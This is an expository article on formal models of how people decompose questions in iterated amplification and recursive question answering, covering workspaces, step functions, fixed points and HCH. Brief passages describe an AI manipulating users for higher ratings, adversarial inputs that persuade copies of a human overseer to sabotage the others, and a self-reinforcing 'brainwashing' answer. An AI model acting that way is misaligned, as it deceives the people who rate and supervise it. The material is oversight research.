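# Formal models of human task decomposition in iterated amplification and recursive question answering

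## Why supervising hard tasks calls for a model of how people break them down

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for any one person to perform or judge. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the AI answer these, and the person combines the answers into a reply to the original question. The AI then learns to produce that reply directly, and the improved AI helps the person with harder questions. Recursive question answering uses the same process without the training. Whoever receives a smaller question may split it again, until someone can answer each question outright.

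Iterated amplification and recursive question answering both depend on which smaller questions a person asks and what they conclude from the answers. A formal model of human task decomposition represents this behaviour as a function from what the person sees to what they do next. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, use such models to analyse these methods and to train machines to take over the person's part.

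### Two transit designs

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, 2018) turned iterated amplification into a working training method. It gives the example of a city that wants an AI to help it choose between two designs for a public transit system. The AI could learn to imitate human judgements about transit designs, but those may be far from the best possible judgements. Alternatively, the AI could learn to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

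Christiano and colleagues would have a person break the comparison up instead. Slightly shortened, the top two levels of their outline look like this:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each design serve well or poorly?
  - How much capacity will each have, and how many people are likely to use it?
  - How often will each be out of service, and how long will people wait?
- Which design costs less in total?
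  - What are the non-financial costs, such as disruption during construction?
  - What will construction cost?
  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

Most of these questions can be split again. To compare construction costs, for example, a person looks for similar projects, estimates what they cost, and works out how this project differs from them.

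Even with every subquestion answered, somebody has to decide how to put the benefits on a common scale and which risks the city is willing to accept. Weighing costs now against costs later involves both facts and values. Interest rates on the city's debt are a matter of fact, but the outline also calls for an evaluation of "our intrinsic time preferences", which research on transit can't supply. Splitting a question into subquestions is *decomposition*, and forming an answer from the subanswers is *recombination*. In this example the person's values enter mostly at recombination. Christiano and colleagues stress this. They have no outside measure of a "good" answer, so the standard exists only in how the person combines the subanswers, and they hope the AI will learn that standard along with the skill.

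### Training signals and where they run out

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting to a training signal, which OpenAI's blog post *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the system is doing. The signal may be a label (this image shows a cat) or a reward (this move won the game). Somebody or something has to produce the signal, though textbook accounts of machine learning usually take it as given.

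A program can sometimes evaluate an AI's work, as when it counts the score in a game of Go. For most useful tasks no such program exists, so people label images, demonstrate the task, or compare an AI's attempts and say which is better, and the AI learns from a reward that reflects their judgements. For some tasks, no single person can do the work or take in enough of what the AI observed to judge whether it acted well. Christiano and colleagues call these tasks "beyond human scale" and give as examples setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

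An AI can learn from the long-term results of its decisions, but only very slowly. Economic growth over several years is some evidence of whether an economic policy worked, for example, but it gives the AI feedback only once every few years. In practice, developers tend to pick a short-term proxy that usually correlates with what they want, but an AI that optimises hard for the proxy can score well without doing what they want. If an AI maximises the satisfaction that users report, it may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

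Relying on people's judgement to supervise hard tasks is a problem because their errors are not random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separates "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, and an AI that learns from human approval learns to look right to its judges, so its remaining mistakes are the ones they do not notice.

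Recent measurements suggest that the margin is already thin on some tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included spotting unsafe plans and catching deceptive answers. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The team chose tasks on which models still err, so these figures do not show how people and models compare in general. On the items Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, but committees that saw a list of AI-generated candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. On the items Google's Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% when Gemini split the task into subtasks and left the uncertain ones to the rater. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons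 are observational, but the results give little support to the idea that an AI assistant by itself makes a person a better judge of AI, and some reason to look closely at how the two divide the work.

The general problem is called scalable oversight, a term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, where it meant making good use of limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, uses it for supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. This shifts the concern from scarce human time to insufficient human ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect time to be the first limit. Leading AI companies report that AI writes 75% or more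 of their new code, and the volume may overwhelm reviewers long before the content becomes too hard for them to understand.

Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI's output. Iterated amplification is one of several proposals for achieving this. Another is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

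### The method and its terms

A *policy* here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as a neural network that answers questions or a person who reads something and responds. Christiano's *Capability Amplification* (2016) illustrates how one policy can yield a better one. A question-answering system cannot answer when asked directly whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system asks it how to quantify solubility, and learns that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

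The person in this story doesn't need to know chemistry. They only need to ask three questions in a sensible order and compare two numbers at the end. In doing so they follow a *decomposition policy*, which takes the original question and the answers received so far and produces either another subquestion or a final reply. We call this policy H, the letter the 2018 paper uses for the human expert. X is the agent, the machine-learning model being trained. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the system that H forms with several copies of X. *Amplification* is the step from X to this larger and slower system. *Distillation* then trains X to give in one step the answers that the larger system reached in many.

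The two steps alternate. At the start X answers at random, so the subanswers are useless and the amplified system is no better than the person alone. X first learns to copy the simple answers that the person can give unaided. The person can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X answers sensibly, and X learns the harder answers too. If all goes well, the amplified system stays somewhat better than X throughout, and X keeps learning from it.

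### Where the idea came from

Christiano set out the main ideas in a series of blog posts in 2016. A January post described a person who can put questions to a perfect imitation of themselves, which can in turn question an imitation of its own, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The post on capability amplification followed in October. In the 2018 paper, Christiano, by then at OpenAI, worked with Shlegeris and Amodei to train models on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of the human.

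Meanwhile Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied how people decompose tasks. Its *Factored Cognition* uses the project's name for any mechanism that breaks sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. It opens with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but works so fast that you see the answer at once. That gives you 25 hours of work, and if each assistant has 100 assistants too, the next level adds another 2,500 hours. Ought ran experiments with people to find out which tasks would stay out of reach however many levels of assistants were added. It later spun off Elicit, a company that took over its intellectual property and most of its staff (Ought, 2023).

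### What a formal model is for

One reason to formalize the person's part, rather than hire sensible people and let them split questions with the AI as they see fit, is that the training needs far more answers than people could produce by hand. Christiano and colleagues therefore record the person's decisions and train a second model, the *human predictor* H′, to imitate them. H′ then stands in for the person when the system generates training data. They expect this to take much less data than learning the whole task, because H′ only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine subanswers. But H′ can learn to imitate a decision only if the record includes what the person was looking at when they made it. If someone splits the transit question in a particular way because of a conversation they had last week, the record doesn't contain what H′ would need to learn that decision. Ought reached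 the same point by asking how to turn thinking into training data. The only concrete way it knew was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

A model of H also describes what the whole process is heading towards, which is otherwise hard to state because there is no set of correct answers to point to. An appendix to Christiano's October 2016 post sketches the argument. Amplifying a policy that does nothing gives a procedure that calls only on H. Amplifying again gives a procedure that calls on H and the previous one, so it too depends only on H, and the same holds at every later stage. Under what Christiano calls "some simple ergodicity assumptions", the sequence settles on a fixed point, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged and that closely resembles HCH. Nobody could compute this policy, but it can be described briefly as H plus the rules by which copies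 of H consult one another, so any vagueness about H makes the goal of the training vague too.

The same description helps researchers look for failures. Christiano defines an *obstruction* as a division of all policies into two sets such that amplification never leads from the first to the second. Arguing that an obstruction exists requires knowing what a single copy of H can see and do, and how much time it has. Christiano also notes that if many copies of a person, working together under the rules, cannot accomplish some task, then no amount of amplification under those rules will reach a policy that can. Researchers can therefore look for the method's limits using only people, before training any model.

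### The central assumption

All of this rests on what Christiano and colleagues call their key assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of X to perform better than one copy alone. In OpenAI's version, a person must be able to identify clear, smaller components of a given piece of the task and do very small instances of the task themselves. For example, someone defending a computer network would split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. The smallest pieces would be judgments such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

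For a single round, the assumption is modest, because the collaboration need not be efficient. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still learn from the amplified system. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not allow parallel work, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Christiano and colleagues add that human organisations, which have all of these problems, often outperform individuals by a wide margin. This is some evidence for the assumption, but members of an organisation spend months learning their jobs, which a copy with a few minutes and one question cannot do. The 2018 experiments used a program to decompose tasks and left the question of whether people can decompose real tasks to later tests.

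Repeating amplification requires a much stronger assumption about people's ability to break questions down. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an introduction for newcomers, explains that each round must break questions slightly too hard for the current AI system into questions it can answer. If this fails at any one jump in difficulty, performance may stall at that level, even if earlier rounds succeeded. A decomposition may also exist that the person is not clever enough to find.

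In an exchange with Christiano that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky could not see how a great many not-so-bright agents would together produce a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of a general AI that none of them understood. Christiano's plan in that exchange is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubts the second step. If he is right, either the copies of H stay weak, or they become strong by carrying out steps whose overall effect nobody has checked. The second outcome would remove much of the reason for keeping a human in the process.

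Bowkis and colleagues raise a narrower difficulty that applies even where decomposition adds capability. Some subquestions remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Decomposition is still worth doing if each subquestion is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for the research tasks they care about. They also object that existing protocols treat recombination as straightforward, although the subanswers' uncertainties are often correlated. In the transit outline, the forecast of how many people will use each design and the estimate of how crowded its bottlenecks will be could both rest on the same guess about the city's growth. Someone who sees only the two answers and treats them as independent support for one design will be overconfident, even if every copy of X did its part well.

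## The human as a policy with typed inputs and outputs

A formal model of H has to specify what the person sees, what they can do next, and whether they read one answer before writing the next question. For example, a person who can only read the two transit forecasts and write a conclusion has no way to check whether both rest on the same guess. If they can ask one more question, they can find out what growth rate each forecast assumed.

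### Questions, workspaces and actions

In programming, a function's *signature* gives the types of its input and output, where a type is a kind of value, such as whole numbers or text. H takes a workspace as input and outputs an action.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews ways to get hard thinking done by people who each work only briefly. Its workspaces have three parts: the question, a body that holds the subquestions so far with their answers, and the reply. The reply stays empty until the person sends it, and then their work is over, so the input to H needs only the first two parts. Ought explains this in prose and worked examples. In the notation of typed programming languages it comes to:

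```
Workspace = Question × List(Question × Answer)
Action    = Ask(Question) | Reply(Answer)
H : Workspace → Δ(Action)
```

Questions and answers are text here, though a fuller model adds a pointer type. The symbol × joins two values into a pair, a list has zero or more entries, and | means "one or the other". Δ(Action) stands for a probability distribution over actions.

H in this form is a *step function* that makes a single decision, and a program around it handles the rest. The program starts by giving H a workspace with an empty list. If H returns Ask(q), the program gets an answer to q from a copy of X (or, in recursive question answering, from another copy of H), adds the question and answer to the list, and gives H the updated workspace. When H returns Reply(a), the program passes a to whoever asked the question.

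Christiano and colleagues trained with a slightly narrower version, in which H asks exactly k subquestions, for a fixed k, and then answers. H therefore never decides when to stop. A person working on real questions would have to decide this, and letting H choose between Ask and Reply makes that decision part of the policy.

The output is a distribution because people vary and because some decompositions use chance on purpose. In one of the 2018 tasks, X has to name the first stop on the shortest path from x to y in a network. The hand-written H asks a copy of X for this stop, then tosses a coin and either asks the same question again or picks a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, it asks further questions to find which is closer to y, and returns that one. The random neighbour may be a better stop than any X would currently give.

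H needs a way to signal that it can't answer a question. In the same experiments, H returns a special symbol, "?", when the answers it receives are inconsistent or inconclusive. For instance, if X names a first stop that is not next to x, H answers the distance question with "?". Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for trying out recursive question answering, has no special value for this, so someone may end up asking "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Patchwork's documentation lists this as a gap.

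### A multiplication, step by step

Ought illustrates the workspace with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The program calls H four times:

| Call | Subquestions and answers H sees | H's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ask: 300 × 5019? |
| 2 | 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700 | Ask: 50 × 5019? |
| 3 | The above, and 50 × 5019 = 250,950 | Ask: 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? |
| 4 | The above, and the sum, 1,761,669 | Reply: 1,761,669 |

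Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of H, who sees a workspace in the same format and may split the question again. The copy that gets 300 × 5019 might ask for 3 × 5019 and then append two zeros to the answer.

The third question contains both earlier answers, so nobody could have written it at the start. The person also did some work that doesn't appear in the workspace. They split 351 into 300 + 50 + 1 and supplied the last product, 1 × 5019, without asking. The model includes such thoughts only if they show up in an action, and at the second call the only trace of the plan is the question "What is 300 × 5019?"

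### Writing all the subquestions in advance

A simpler model splits the person's work into two functions. One lists the subquestions, and the other combines the answers:

```
decompose : Question → List(Question)
combine   : Question × List(Question × Answer) → Answer
```

With this *fixed-plan* signature, the person acts only twice per question, however many subquestions there are, and all the subquestions can be asked at once. For the multiplication, decompose would list 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. But combine must return the final answer, so whoever does the combining has to add the three products without help, whereas in the step-by-step version the person handed the addition to somebody else.

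Some decompositions fit the fixed plan. In one task that Christiano and colleagues used, X has to add up the values of a function over every string of six binary digits that matches a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. H asks for the sum with the first star set to 0, asks again with it set to 1, and adds the results. H can write both subquestions from the pattern alone. In another task, a rule σ sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and X has to say where an item x ends up after many applications. To apply σ eight times, H asks where x is after four applications, and needs that answer to write the second question, which asks where the resulting item is after four more.

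In such cases, a fixed plan can require many more questions. Suppose a box contains cards, each with a digit on it, and each question reveals one card. The digit on the first card determines which of ten second cards to turn over. Each second card has its own set of ten third cards, and its digit determines which of them to turn over. The digit on the third card is the answer. Someone who reads each answer before asking the next question needs three questions. Someone who has to write down all the questions first needs 111, to cover the first card, all ten second cards and all hundred third cards. They can't leave any out, because for every card there is some arrangement of digits in which that card is turned over and the answer depends on its digit.

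In general, suppose a person asks k questions one after another and each has m possible answers. There is one first question, there are up to m second questions (one for each answer to the first), up to m² third questions, and so on. A plan that covers every case therefore needs up to

1 + m + m² + … + m^(k−1) = (m^k − 1)/(m − 1)

questions. With m = 10 and k = 3 this gives 111. With a thousand possible answers to each question, still not many for answers in free text, three questions turn into 1,001,001.

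The formula gives the worst case, in which every line of questioning leads to different questions. Under the rule σ, the lines overlap. A fixed plan can find where x is after two applications by looking up σ for all 64 items. That is slightly fewer than the 65 lookups in the formula, but far more than the two a person needs when working step by step.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem takes, know the case of yes/no answers well. *Hierarchical Unambiguity* notes that 2^k − 1 questions fixed in advance can always replace k adaptive ones, because they can include every question that could come up. This count is the formula with m = 2. The paper also constructs a setting in which 2^k − 2 questions are not enough for certain classes of problems.

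Recursion does not remove this limitation, because the copies who receive the subquestions work under the same signature. If decompose always lists the same subquestions for the same question, the top question determines every question in the tree, and no answer influences what anyone asks. A broader question ("What do all the cards show?") would avoid the need for so many subquestions, but one person would then have to read 111 digits, and with longer paths the answer soon becomes too long for anyone to read.

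Letting the combining step ask a further question solves the problem. If combine returns an Action instead of an Answer, it can read the first card and ask for the second. The two functions together can then do whatever the step function can, because decompose lists the first question that H would ask and combine behaves as H does from then on. A step function can also carry out any fixed plan by asking the listed questions in order and ignoring the answers until the end. The only disadvantage of modelling the person as a step function is therefore the time lost by not sending all the questions out together, and allowing H to ask several questions in a single action could recover most of it.

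### Conditions on the person

The signature H : Workspace → Δ(Action) describes a real person only if, among other conditions, the workspace has a limited size. Ought wants the visible part to have a fixed finite size, whatever form the workspace takes, so that H's policy is also finite. In principle, somebody could then write the policy out as a table with one row for every possible workspace.

*Universality and security amplification* gives a security reason for tightly limiting the size of H's input. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as an argument that persuades one copy of H to sabotage the others' work. Using ten copies does not help, since the same argument will persuade all ten. But if people only ever see simple inputs, researchers can search those inputs for attacks beforehand. One person who writes a test query every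 thirty seconds for forty hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that testers who put a little effort into looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10³⁰, and does not know where in between attacks would begin. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ phrases of two words and 10²⁸ phrases of seven. Christiano counts only queries a person is likely to think of, so many would be longer than these phrases, but the estimates are guesses and the window is still very small.

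Such a small window removes some of a person's abilities. Christiano gives the example of a translator, who has learned from many sentences but may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence as a whole. If no copy of H can see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the system may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the group can still learn to make good use of outside sources, including human experts.

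A second condition is a time limit. Ought gives H fifteen minutes, so a person answering alone can solve only problems that fit into that time. The limit could apply to the whole workspace or to each action. The signature treats each action as a separate call. When Ought considers letting people edit a workspace, it also suggests giving H fifteen minutes for a single action instead of several. The multiplication could then take up to an hour of human time at the top level.

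The person must also keep no memory outside the workspace. In Patchwork, Ought explicitly assumes that H is a "pure function from contexts to actions", where a context is the view of a workspace at one moment. This means that H's action depends only on the context. Patchwork can therefore store each context with the action the person took, and repeat that action without asking anyone when the same context comes up again. For example, once someone has worked out 50 × 5019, Patchwork can reuse the answer when a later question needs it.

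Patchwork's assumption is stricter than the signature, because it allows only one action per context where the signature allows a distribution. The coin-tossing routine for shortest paths sometimes asks the same question twice to allow for two different answers, but a system that stores the first answer would return it both times. It would also repeat any mistake the first person made. A real person breaks the assumption in other ways, for instance by remembering what they worked out for a previous workspace. As a substitute for memory, Patchwork offers a scratchpad, a field of the workspace that the person can overwrite with notes, though these only help if someone has time to write them and the next person has time to read them.

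The last condition is that a good reply helps whoever asked the question. Ought states the person's job as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you". This short instruction is enough because only the asker receives the reply. If people could change data that distant parts of the tree also use, they would need to know what those parts expected. But the person cannot see the asker's workspace, so they have to guess the question's purpose from its wording. In one of Ought's examples, somebody asks for the size of a football field and learns that an American football field covers 4,351 square metres. If the asker meant soccer, they needed 7,140. The answer was reasonable given what the answerer saw, so the asker has to include in the question whatever the answerer must know about its purpose.

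### What the person does while waiting

The model assumes that answers to subquestions arrive instantly. People take time to answer, and if that time counted against the asker's fifteen minutes, the whole tree of subquestions would have to finish within those fifteen minutes. Adding more levels of helpers would then add very little thinking time. Ought discusses three ways to deal with this in experiments.

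The experimenter could stop the asker's clock until the answer comes back. The asker would keep everything they had in mind, but they could also go on thinking while they wait, so the time limit would no longer limit how long they think. Their next action would also depend on more than the workspace.

The experimenter could also stop the clock and bring in a different worker after each subquestion. One person works up to the first question, and another reads the workspace with its answer and takes the next step. This implements the step function directly with people, but it loses any plan the first worker didn't write down. In the multiplication, the second worker sees only that the first asked for 300 × 5019, and has to guess whether the plan was to add 50 × 5019 and 5019 or to compute 400 × 5019 as well and interpolate. This hardly matters with round numbers, but a worker who takes over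 an argument about transit policy could easily misread where it was going. Ought considers the loss acceptable if workers can leave notes, and thinks this option is the best of the three.

In the remaining option, the asker writes a simple program to combine the answers and sends it out along with the subquestions. Nobody then has to wait, because the asker's work ends when the questions go out. However, no person looks at the answers before the program uses them. Ought describes such computations as "tail-recursive with respect to human computation", meaning that once a person has delegated something, they do no further work on that question. A program that adds three numbers is enough for the multiplication, but for the transit designs, before seeing any forecasts, someone would have to write a program that weighs them against one another. A program that passes the answers to another person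 in a new question would bring back human judgement, as would a combining step that can ask questions.

### Which human, how long, and through which channel

HCH, the unlimited version of the process, leaves the same points open, so it is better thought of as a family of schemes with parameters h, t and ℓ. The parameter h specifies which human sits at each node of the tree and in what surroundings, t is the time limit, and ℓ is the communication channel, which determines what kind of message may pass between nodes and how long it may be. A node is a person of the kind h describes who receives a question q and exists for time t. During that time they may create as many new nodes as they like, each with its own question q′, and they receive each output immediately. When their time is up, they must give an output that ℓ allows. New nodes have the same h, t and ℓ, so the tree has no depth limit,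 and the whole scheme is a single node given the original question.

These parameters correspond to parts of the signature. The channel determines the types Question and Answer, which distinguishes weak HCH, where only plain text passes between copies, from strong HCH, where messages may contain pointers. A tight limit on ℓ also restricts what each person sees. The parameter h determines the function H, and it can specify a person's training as well as their identity. It could describe a worker hired online who relies on common sense, or the same worker after weeks with a manual on splitting questions safely, written by a research team that has tested how people apply it. In the extreme case, a team could write out the responses to every permitted input, and H would be a table with no person involved.

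The choice affects why anyone would trust the result. One hope for iterated amplification is that AI systems will learn to reason as sensible people do, without researchers having to foresee every problem. Replacing the person with a table loses most of this benefit. If a question contains a typing error, a person will usually see what it was meant to say, while a table fails unless somebody thought to include the misspelt version. But researchers can inspect a table, or a person who closely follows a manual, much more thoroughly than they can predict a stranger's good sense. Anyone who claims that HCH could or could not do a task safely therefore has to specify h, t and ℓ. The answer could well differ between a careful expert with an hour and a page of text, and a worker who sees ten words.

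### From free text to an action

The simplest way to turn a person's writing into the Action that the signature requires is to have them write in a fixed form. In Ought's Patchwork, they type one of four commands: *ask* followed by a subquestion, *scratch* followed by new notes, *unlock* followed by the label of data they want to see, or *reply* followed by the answer. The program identifies the kind of action from the command word and takes its content from the text that follows. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) introduces Affable, a successor written by Derek Elkins, which has a similar interface and which Ought describes as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language.

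Christiano and colleagues restrict the language in their toy tasks. They write most items as pairs drawn from eight identifiers, which gives 64 items. Each question or fact consists of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30. In the two tasks with several kinds of question, a special symbol at the front marks the kind. This leaves almost nothing to interpret, but the language is too limited for discussing something like a transit system.

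When the text is free-form, copies of H can interpret it. Suppose the group has agreed on a message describing what the system should output, and a program has to extract the exact characters. The program asks for the first character and for the rest of the string, then repeats both questions on the rest. To identify a character, it asks for its ASCII code, the number computers use to represent it. It reads this code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even, then repeating both questions on half the number, rounded down, until it reaches zero. At each step before zero, an even number gives the binary digit 0 and an odd number gives 1, starting from the last digit. For example, 5 is odd, 2 is even and 1 is odd, which gives 101, or 5 in binary.

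The program needs to parse only the replies "yes" and "no". When it asks for half the number or for the rest of the string, it can pass the reply along in the next question without parsing it. If the reply to a yes/no question is anything other than "yes" or "no", the program asks again. Since ASCII codes go up to 127, one character takes at most fifteen yes/no questions, so extracting even a short sentence this way takes hundreds of calls. The program can leave a message as it is if only another copy of H will read it. The yes/no questions ensure that the program always ends up with a well-formed value, but it cannot distinguish a wrong "yes" from a right one.

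## Recursion, its limit, and finite budgets

The step function H describes how one person works on a question and leaves open who answers the subquestions. Whoever that is, H and the helpers together take a question and return an answer, so they can in turn serve as helpers to another copy of H. Anything that takes a question and returns an answer is an *answerer* here. Like H, an answerer may reply differently to the same question on different occasions. Amplification turns one answerer into another:

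```
Answerer = Question → Δ(Answer)
Amp      : Answerer → Answerer
```

Amp(X) is the answerer in which H works on the question and X answers each subquestion. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls Amp the "amplification operator". Every application of Amp uses the same H.

### Unrolling the recursion

In *Capability Amplification*, Christiano starts from a trivial answerer, ∅, which replies "nil" to everything. Take the multiplication 351 × 5019 again, and suppose that each person has time for one piece of arithmetic: multiplying by a single digit, adding two numbers, or putting zeros on the end of a number. The first rounds then go like this:

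| Answerer | 3 × 5019 | 300 × 5019 | 351 × 5019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | nil | nil | nil |
| Amp(∅) | 15,057 | I don't know | I don't know |
| Amp(Amp(∅)) | 15,057 | 1,505,700 | I don't know |
| Amp(Amp(Amp(∅))) | 15,057 | 1,505,700 | 1,761,669 |

Amp(∅) is a person whose helpers are useless. This person can work out 3 × 5019, but for 300 × 5019 they would ask a helper for 3 × 5019 and get "nil". After a second round, the helper can work out 3 × 5019, so the asker just adds two zeros. After a third, the person at the top gets good answers from their helpers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and the final sum.

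After any number of rounds, the result is still a short rule for combining copies of H, but carrying it out takes a lot of work. If everyone asks k subquestions, n rounds require a tree of 1 + k + … + k^(n−1) people.

A fixed point of Amp is an answerer X with X = Amp(X), and HCH is supposed to be one. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016 and republished in 2018, defines HCH circularly, through a person named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, asked how the recursion ever ends, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect simulation of him does the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that some ways of using the machine fail and others work. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody works on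 the question. If he answers the questions he can and splits the others, the process should end.

### Copying the answer and reversing it

Two bad strategies show what can go wrong with X = Amp(X). Suppose a question can only be answered "yes" or "no", and let p be the probability that the answerer says "yes".

In the first, H asks the same question again and copies the answer. Amplification then changes nothing, so every value of p is a fixed point. The equation holds whether HCH answers "yes", "no" or either one at random, and H's behaviour gives no reason to prefer any of these.

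In the second, H asks the helper the same question and gives the opposite answer. If the helper says "yes" with probability p, H says "yes" with probability 1 − p. These are equal only when p = ½, so the only fixed point is a coin flip. Repeated amplification never reaches it from a helper who always says "no", because the answers alternate between "yes" and "no" forever.

Christiano claims that the sequence ∅, Amp(∅), Amp(Amp(∅)), … converges to a fixed point under "some simple ergodicity assumptions", which the post does not state. Roughly, a random process is ergodic if its starting point eventually stops affecting it. Neither copying nor reversing the previous answer meets this condition. Copying preserves the starting answer forever, and reversing gives an answer that depends on both the starting answer and whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

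Adding a little randomness makes the second strategy converge. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005), in *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*, study equations in which a random value depends on several independent copies of itself. X = Amp(X) has this form. One of their examples amounts to an H who reverses the answer with probability q and otherwise copies it. The new probability of "yes" is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is |1 − 2q| times as far from ½ as p was. With q = 0.9 and a helper who starts by saying "no", the probabilities are 0, 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and so on, approaching 0.5. The sequence converges, as Christiano says, but to a coin flip, so convergence alone doesn't show that the answers are good.

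### When a fixed point exists

A fixed point always exists if there are finitely many questions and answers, H asks at most k subquestions per workspace, and separate copies answer independently. An answerer is then a finite list of probabilities, one for each pair of question and answer. The probability that Amp(X) gives a certain answer is a sum over all the ways the workspace could develop, where each term is the product of H's probabilities of acting and X's probabilities of answering. This sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in X's probabilities, so Amp is continuous. Amp also maps the set of answerers, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one answerer X therefore satisfies Amp(X) = X.

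The argument fails if answerers must be deterministic. The strategy of reversing the answer then has no fixed point, since neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. Patchwork assumes a deterministic H, so its model has no HCH for someone who follows this strategy.

Christiano had worked on a closely related problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves the existence of an oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it. The oracle answers whether a program returns 1 with probability above a given number. A contradiction could arise if a program queries whether it will itself return 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids this by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), no other answer to that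 program is valid.

These oracles must also handle infinitely many programs, for which Brouwer's theorem is not enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the infinite-dimensional version of a related theorem by Kakutani. With finitely many questions, a computer could in principle solve the polynomial equations, although there would be astronomically many of them. Christiano calls the limit of amplification uncomputable, which fits the unbounded case. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) likewise shows that a program can approach some reflective oracle through successive guesses, but no program can compute one outright.

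### When there is only one

The commenter cousin_it raised a more worrying possibility than a coin flip, which is that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Such an answer would satisfy X = Amp(X). Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined, even for a fully specified H, unless the questions are "well-founded". If a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and Christiano wouldn't count on the method to find the right one by itself.

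Questions are well-founded if every subquestion is smaller than its parent question on some measure that cannot keep decreasing forever. If the measure is a non-negative integer, a person with a question of size 0 cannot ask any subquestions, so their answer depends only on H. A person with a question of size 1 can ask only questions of size 0, whose answers H has already determined, and the same reasoning applies to each larger size. H therefore determines the answer to every question, and amplification reaches the answer to a question of size s after s + 1 rounds, whatever answerer it started from. The universal answer then cannot sustain itself in a loop, although it could still enter the tree if a person wrote it unprompted.

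In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to reading long texts. A program splits the text into k parts, splits those again as needed, and calls the language model only on pieces no longer than a limit τ. For a text of length n, the depth is log(n/τ) to base k, rounded up. A text of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) split four ways, with a limit of 8,000, needs two levels of splitting and produces sixteen pieces. The paper compares this system with one in which the model writes its own control code and determines when to stop. The system with guaranteed termination was more accurate in 29 of 36 comparisons and 3.3 to 4.1 times faster.

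Unlike text, most questions have no obvious size. In the transit example, a person who wants to know what construction will cost asks what similar projects cost, and it is hard to say in what sense the second question is smaller.

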